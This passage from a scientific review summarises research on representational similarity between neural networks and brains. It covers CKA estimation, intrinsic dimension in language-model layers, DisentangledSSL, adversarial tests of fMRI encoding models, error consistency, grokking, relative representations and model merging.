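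The assumption about tasks is the main weakness. Real tasks usually require the same answer for two photographs of a cat, so their targets are correlated between inputs. Harvey and colleagues discuss relaxing this assumption. They also acknowledge that the theory covers linear regression but not classifiers, and that the main results concern a finite set of inputs rather than the population they were sampled from.

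Later experiments also showed that similar geometry implies similar function but not the reverse. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. As the similarity between two layers approached 1, the chance that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. But stitching often worked well between dissimilar layers too. Two networks can solve the same task without keeping the same irrelevant details. Almudévar and Ortega compared only networks of the same broad type and did not test transformers, the design behind most language models.

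Harvey and Williams returned to the problem of finite samples in November 2026. With Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, they proved that no formula can estimate CKA or the squared Procrustes distance from samples entirely without bias. The squared distance between the two centred tables of inner products does have an unbiased estimate, once each table is divided by its number of neurons. The bound on its variance shrinks with

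1/n + 1/d_X + 1/d_Y,

where d_X and d_Y are the numbers of sampled neurons. With 100 images and 50 neurons per system, the sum is 0.05. Doubling the images lowers it only to 0.045, but doubling the neurons in both systems lowers it to 0.03. The rate does not worsen for complex inputs such as natural images. The theory assumes that researchers sample neurons at random, which Xiong and colleagues concede may be impossible in a real brain.

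### Why the middle layers of language models match the brain best

An encoding model is a regression that predicts measured brain activity from a network's representations. For language models, the middle layers usually give the best predictions. Cheng and Antonello wanted to know why, since the last layers are better at predicting the next word, which is what the models are trained to do.

Cheng and Antonello used three sizes of the language model OPT, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion. The brain data came from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, in three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. For every layer of each model, they fitted a linear regression to predict the activity of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from the layer's activity.

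They then measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its representations vary. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although locating them in a room takes three coordinates. The method, GRIDE, divides each point's distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour by its distance to its k-th. For evenly spread points in d dimensions, the ratio is about 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Cheng and Antonello applied GRIDE to 10,000 passages of 20 words and repeated this for five random samples.

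Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted the brain better. The correlation across layers, averaged over voxels, was between 0.85 and 0.96 for the four models. In the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, brain prediction peaked at layer 17, where the error in next-word prediction began to fall sharply. CKA between layers also showed a break near the peak in dimension, separating earlier layers from later ones. The change was more gradual in Pythia. Its peaks in dimension and brain prediction both settled at layer 13 during training, so a layer's position in the network cannot by itself explain the match.

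Cheng and Antonello infer that language models work in two phases. The early layers combine words into a rich representation of meaning, and the later layers discard much of it to choose the next word. On their account, brains resemble the product of the first phase. The layers that are best at prediction are not the ones that match the brain best. One might expect them to be if brains and language models were alike only because both learn by predicting what comes next, which is the main rival explanation. But every layer developed through training on next-word prediction, so the result does not show that this training is irrelevant.

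Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) tested six language models and three speech models in a larger follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. They added recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people. Across all the models' layers, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for the electrodes. When they entered dimension and next-word error into one statistical model of the fMRI results, dimension accounted for the whole effect. For the electrodes, both mattered, but dimension had about four times the effect of next-word error. The fMRI pattern did not hold in the smaller WavLM speech model, where the correlation was −0.14.

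High dimension could also help simply by giving the regression more to work with. To check this, Cheng and colleagues built random features of increasing dimension that contained no learned knowledge of language. Predictions from these features levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 with brain activity, even when the dimension exceeded 150. Predictions from the best layers of trained models exceeded 0.1, although those layers had lower dimensions. High dimension therefore seems to be a sign of useful features, not the cause of the match with brain activity. This weakens the workshop paper's suggestion that combining layers to raise their dimension might improve encoding models.

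Cheng and colleagues also trained the smaller WavLM model directly on fMRI data. It then predicted brain activity better, and both its intrinsic dimension and the amount of semantic information in the layer rose. This is the strongest evidence that the three are linked, although it comes from one layer of one speech model. Intrinsic dimension also does not show which features the brain and the models share.

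### Separating shared from specific information

A photograph and its caption share only some of their information. Wang and colleagues developed DisentangledSSL, a method that learns one representation for the shared information and another for what is specific to each kind of data. Ordinary contrastive training on pairs, as in the image-text model CLIP, concentrates on the shared part.

The ideal shared representation of the first kind of data, X¹, would contain all its information about the second, X², and nothing else. Often no such representation exists. Suppose X¹ is an exact temperature and X² is a person's report of "hot" or "cold", with "hot" becoming steadily more likely as the temperature rises. Every fraction of a degree changes the odds, so keeping all the information about the report means keeping the exact temperature, and most of that information can't be inferred from the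 report. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in drug screening, where a molecule's structure determines how it acts but images of the treated cells show only some of the effects.

Their method therefore makes a trade-off in two steps. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first step finds a shared representation Z of X¹ that maximises

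I(Z; X²) − β I(Z; X¹ | X²).

The second term is information in Z about X¹ that X² does not supply. A larger β removes more of it, at the cost of some shared information. In the temperature example, raising β would give a coarser scale. The second step finds a specific representation S that maximises

I(S, Z₂; X¹) − λ I(S; Z₁),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the shared representations from the first step, computed from X¹ and X². S must therefore add what Z₂ lacks about X¹ while overlapping as little as possible with Z₁. The same two steps apply to X² with the roles reversed.

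Wang and colleagues proved that if an ideal representation exists, the first step finds it for any positive β, and that otherwise β controls the trade-off. The proofs apply to exact mutual information, but the training uses approximations, such as a contrastive loss and a penalty that pushes S and Z₁ towards being orthogonal, so the guarantees do not fully cover the trained networks.

Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on each method's representations, using five standard datasets. The table gives its accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

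| Dataset | DisentangledSSL | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (hospital records) | 66.44 (0.31) | 66.11 (0.64) |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 77.45 (0.06) | 76.87 (0.45) |
| MOSI (sentiment) | 65.16 (0.81) | 65.02 (1.96) |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 64.24 (1.54) | 63.58 (1.45) |
| MUSTARD (sarcasm) | 61.60 (2.61) | 58.21 (2.21) |

DisentangledSSL scored highest every time, but most of the margins are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain was on sarcasm, where the specific representations contributed most. That makes sense if sarcasm depends on a mismatch between a speaker's words and their tone or expression.

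In the drug-screening test, the method had to identify which molecule had caused a given cell response, using only the shared representations. On a set of cell images, the right molecule was among the top 30 candidates 22.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the best competitor and 9.0% by chance. Setting β to zero lowered DisentangledSSL's figure to 20.2%, so removing specific information helped. On a second set, which recorded gene activity, DisentangledSSL reached 30.8%, compared with 30.1% for the best competitor. However, a competitor that learned both representations at once ranked the right molecule first more often, 4.67% of the time compared with 4.48% for DisentangledSSL.

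## What did the other accepted papers find about similarity and merging?

Two of the 24 papers in the proceedings volume won prizes. The other 22 include comparisons of networks with brains, but also papers on image editing and medical diagnosis. Sorting all 24 by the main subject in their titles, as PMLR lists them, gives four groups:

| Subject | Papers | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models with brains or human behaviour | 6 | Vision models and brain activity (2), transformers and the brain, multimodal models and social brain regions, human and machine errors, cognitive alignment |
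| Theory and measures | 5 | Similarity measures (the 2 prize-winners), delayed generalisation, categorical structure, activation functions |
| Joining or aligning networks | 3 | Stitching, an adapter between large pretrained models, linked autoencoders for data of several kinds |
| Looser link to the theme | 10 | Image editing (2), diagnosis from brain data (2), medical models, reconstructing images from brain recordings, continual learning, memory networks, debiasing, data augmentation |

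Some papers could fit in another category. For example, the one on human and machine errors proposes a new measure, and the one on reconstructing images uses brain recordings, though not to compare a brain with a network. Moving them would change the counts only slightly. Only three papers deal with joining or aligning networks, although UniReps had presented merging, stitching and reuse as the main practical applications.

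The programme from UniReps (2024) lists no speakers or titles for the contributed talks, so it is unclear which papers the organisers chose.

### Similar brain scores from different models

Networks with very different designs often predict brain activity about equally well. They may have converged on the brain's way of representing images, or the usual tests may be too coarse to tell them apart. McNeal, Deb and Murty (2024), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI responses*, found evidence for the second explanation. They searched for the tiny changes to an image that would most shift the fMRI responses predicted by encoding models. The models were all highly vulnerable to such changes, but to different degrees.

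Equally accurate models can differ in this way. For example, suppose two numbers, a and b, describe each image, and b is 0 in every natural photograph. A model that predicts a brain response of a and another that predicts a + 10b will get the same score on any set of natural photographs. But if someone alters a photograph in a way that raises only b, from 0 to 0.1, the second model's prediction increases by 1 while the first model's stays the same.

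*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2025) reports that every model's predictions for new images had a correlation above 0.46 with measured brain responses. The models varied little in accuracy, with a normalised variance of 0.002, but more in robustness to adversarially altered images, with a variance of 0.025. Training networks on altered images made them more robust but worse at predicting brain activity. Sparse mappings, which base each prediction on only a few of the network's features, improved robustness by up to 51% without reducing accuracy.

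A larger follow-up, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), tested 14 networks on brain data from four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. The data covered three regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. McNeal and Ratan Murty designed small image changes to shift one model's prediction, then applied them to the other models. If the models had the same local geometry, meaning that they were most sensitive to the same small changes, the other models' predictions should have shifted too. For standard networks, they mostly did not. Changes designed for networks with robust training transferred better, and altered the images in ways that made sense for the brain region. These networks also predicted brain responses about as well as the others, so the loss of accuracy in the workshop paper may depend on which networks one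 compares.

The argument assumes that the brain's response stays the same when people cannot see the change. McNeal and Ratan Murty checked in a pilot experiment that the changes were too small to notice, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how the changes affect fMRI responses. Prince (2025) provides more direct evidence. In the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, images designed with a robust network controlled the firing of neurons better than images designed with a standard version of the same network. The problem also extends to hearing. Skrill (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness*, found that standard and robust networks made nearly identical predictions of fMRI responses to natural sounds.

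A network can also score well while missing part of what the brain represents. *Comparing Representations in Static and Dynamic Vision Models to the Human Brain* (Karimi and Anzellotti, 2024) compared brain responses to naturalistic videos with networks trained on static or moving images. The networks trained on moving images matched the brain better in every region, including those that researchers had associated with static information.

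Some of these networks used optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of a scene moves across the image. They explained variation in brain responses that was left unexplained by masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. Karimi and Anzellotti conclude that masked autoencoders differ from the brain in the early stages of visual processing, even though they perform well on many tasks. Tests with still photographs, such as those in the follow-up by McNeal and Ratan Murty, could not reveal a difference in how networks handle motion. Training on video may not be enough either. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compares video networks with changing activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, and its title describes the result.

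### Noise in human answers

Limited tests can make networks look more alike than they are, but noisy data can make people look less alike. Alvarez and Konkle, in *Decision-margin consistency*, demonstrated this for error consistency, a common measure of whether two observers make mistakes on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020, using the formula

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

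where c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share one would expect from their accuracy alone. In one experiment, people sorted edge-filtered images, which show little more than outlines, into 16 categories and were right 87.1% of the time on average. Two people with that accuracy would match on 77.5% of images by chance. The average κ was 0.32, which corresponds to matching on about 85%.

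When Alvarez and Konkle had 45 people classify each of 160 images twice, the participants often changed their answers. The average agreement (κ) was 0.54 between a person's first and second answers, and 0.31 between different people. Some of the disagreement between people may therefore come from inconsistent answers rather than differences in how they process images.

Alvarez and Konkle estimate that noise accounts for up to 69% of the variance in single answers, by squaring the correlation of 0.55 between a person's first and second answers. This probably overstates the noise. If the two answers share the same signal and have independent noise, the correlation itself is the signal's share of the variance, which leaves 45% for noise. On the same assumption, the correlation between two people would rise from 0.33 for single answers to 0.33/0.55 = 0.6 without noise. It would be 0.43 after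 averaging two answers per person, which is what Alvarez and Konkle found. Noise therefore hides much of the agreement between people, but some of their differences are real.

Their alternative measure, decision-margin consistency, compares how difficult each image is for the two observers. For a network, the decision margin is the score for the correct category minus the highest score for a wrong one, divided by √2. If a network gives a photograph of a cat scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "lorry", the margin is 2/√2, or about 1.4. If the photograph showed a dog and the scores were the same, the margin would be about −1.4. For people, Alvarez and Konkle use the proportion of correct answers to each image. Decision-margin consistency is the correlation between the two observers' values across all the images.

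On existing datasets, this measure gave much higher agreement between people than error consistency did, but only modestly higher agreement between people and networks. Alvarez and Konkle conclude that the gap between humans and machines is larger than researchers had thought.

Part of the increase may come from averaging over people, which removes individual differences as well as noise. In the repeated experiment, the group's average accuracy on each image correlated at 0.937 between first and second answers. If people vary independently around a common pattern, and any two have a noise-free correlation of 0.6, one person's noise-free correlation with the group average would be √0.6, or about 0.77. That is a fairer standard for a network than the agreement between two group averages, because a network is a single observer.

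Measurements of error consistency are also usually noisy, yet researchers had reported them without confidence intervals, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper. The Brain-Score benchmark uses error consistency to rank networks, so some differences in rank may be due to chance.

### Changes in representations during training

In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) studied how representations change during "grokking", in which a network learns its training examples but performs poorly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly improves. Earlier theoretical work had linked the improvement to a switch from "lazy" learning, in which the network mainly reuses features it had at the start, to "rich" learning, in which it develops new ones.

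Researchers can detect that switch with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network with weights θ and a single output f, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′),

where each gradient shows how the output for an input changes as the weights change. The kernel therefore shows how strongly a small training step on one input affects the output for another. In lazy learning the NTK stays close to its starting value, and in rich learning it moves away.

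In image classification tests, Zheng and colleagues found that the NTK changed well before performance on new images improved, so rich learning alone did not cause the sudden improvement. Manifold capacity rose sharply at the same time as performance. Capacity roughly measures how many categories a linear classifier can separate for a given number of units, and it tends to be higher when the images in each category form a compact cluster. When performance on new images improved without a delay, capacity did not rise sharply.

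The geometry changed at the same time as performance improved, but this does not show that the change in geometry caused the improvement. A network needs to separate the categories to classify new images, so separation and accuracy should rise together. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports later experiments that tested the causal claim by directly altering the geometry of the representations during training. This consistently affected the delay across several tasks and network designs. How the geometry affects the delay is still unknown.

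*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers added a training pressure that favoured either the task's true structure or a shuffled version of it. With the true structure, representations of new examples began to group by class thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before accuracy jumped, whereas with the shuffled structure they did not do so until late in training. The early grouping differs from the simultaneous change Zheng and colleagues saw, perhaps because of the added pressure or the different measure of geometry.

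The experiment also shows that a high CKA score can be misleading. The researchers used CKA to compare a network's representations during training with its final ones. One control network scored highly without ever learning the task's structure, because its representations stopped changing once it had memorised the training examples.

### Stitching without a conversion layer

In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues found a way to stitch networks together without training a conversion layer. Three of them helped run the 2024 workshop.

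Their method uses a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describes every other input by its similarity to each anchor. If z(x) is a network's representation of input x and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the relative representation is

r(x) = (cos(z(x), z(a₁)), …, cos(z(x), z(a_k))).

The cosine depends on the angle between two representations, so rotating all of them together doesn't change it. If the later layers of network B are trained on relative representations, they can also take them from the early layers of network A, as long as both networks use matching anchors.

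Cosines change if each unit's activity is scaled by a different factor. Suppose a network represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (1, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.71. If the second unit responds ten times as strongly, the dog becomes (1, 10) and the cosine falls to 0.10. Such rescaling is one of the parameter symmetries of ReLU networks, so two networks that compute the same function can have different relative representations.

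García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, added a normalisation step that makes the method insensitive to such rescaling and to the order of the units. For example, dividing each unit's activity by its spread across the inputs would cancel the factor of ten. They also added a fine-tuning penalty that encourages examples of the same class to cluster. Both changes improved stitching in their tests on a language task.

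Normalisation helps to show whether networks converge on their own, because it removes superficial differences between existing representations. The clustering penalty changes the networks to make them more compatible, so better stitching after adding it is useful in practice but does not show that the networks would have become similar without it.

### Model merging

None of the 24 titles mentions merging weights, and it is unclear whether any of the 2024 extended abstracts dealt with it. The proceedings may not show all the work on merging, since important work on it at the 2023 workshop was not in that year's PMLR volume. One example was *ZipIt!*, by Stoica, Bolya and colleagues, which merges networks trained on different tasks from different starting weights. It can combine similar features within one network as well as across networks, and can leave the later layers separate. They reported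 an improvement of 20–50% over earlier methods.

Two of the 2024 organisers published merging research at the main NeurIPS conference that year. Earlier methods reorder units for only one pair of networks at a time. With three or more networks, going from network A to B, then to C and back to A, may not restore the original order. *C2M3* (Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, 2024) matches every network to a single common order, which guarantees that the units return to their original order.

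Merging did appear in the proceedings of the 2025 workshop. One common method starts with copies of a network that researchers have fine-tuned for different tasks. If θ₀ contains the original weights and θᵢ the weights after training on task i, the merged weights are

θ = θ₀ + λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀).

The result depends heavily on λ, which researchers often choose using the same data they later use to evaluate the merged network. *Weight Weaving* (Chaves, Valle and Avila, 2026) instead combines the weights obtained with many values of λ, for example by averaging them. This method needs no evaluation data and raised the average accuracy of existing merging methods by up to 15.9 percentage points.

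*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why adding these differences works. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, each difference θᵢ − θ₀ points in the direction that reduces the error on task i fastest. Adding the differences is then the same as taking a step to reduce the total error on all the tasks. With longer training, this equivalence is no longer exact.

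Isola, one of the 2024 speakers, has since worked on a way to merge networks without averaging their weights. *Model Merging via Averaged Representational Similarity*, by Wang, Subramaniam and colleagues, averages the networks' tables of inner products between inputs, the same tables that CKA compares. These tables don't depend on the order of the units, so the two networks with swapped units in the earlier example have the same table, and averaging leaves it unchanged. But the averaged table covers only a fixed set of inputs, so obtaining a network that can process new ones takes a further step.
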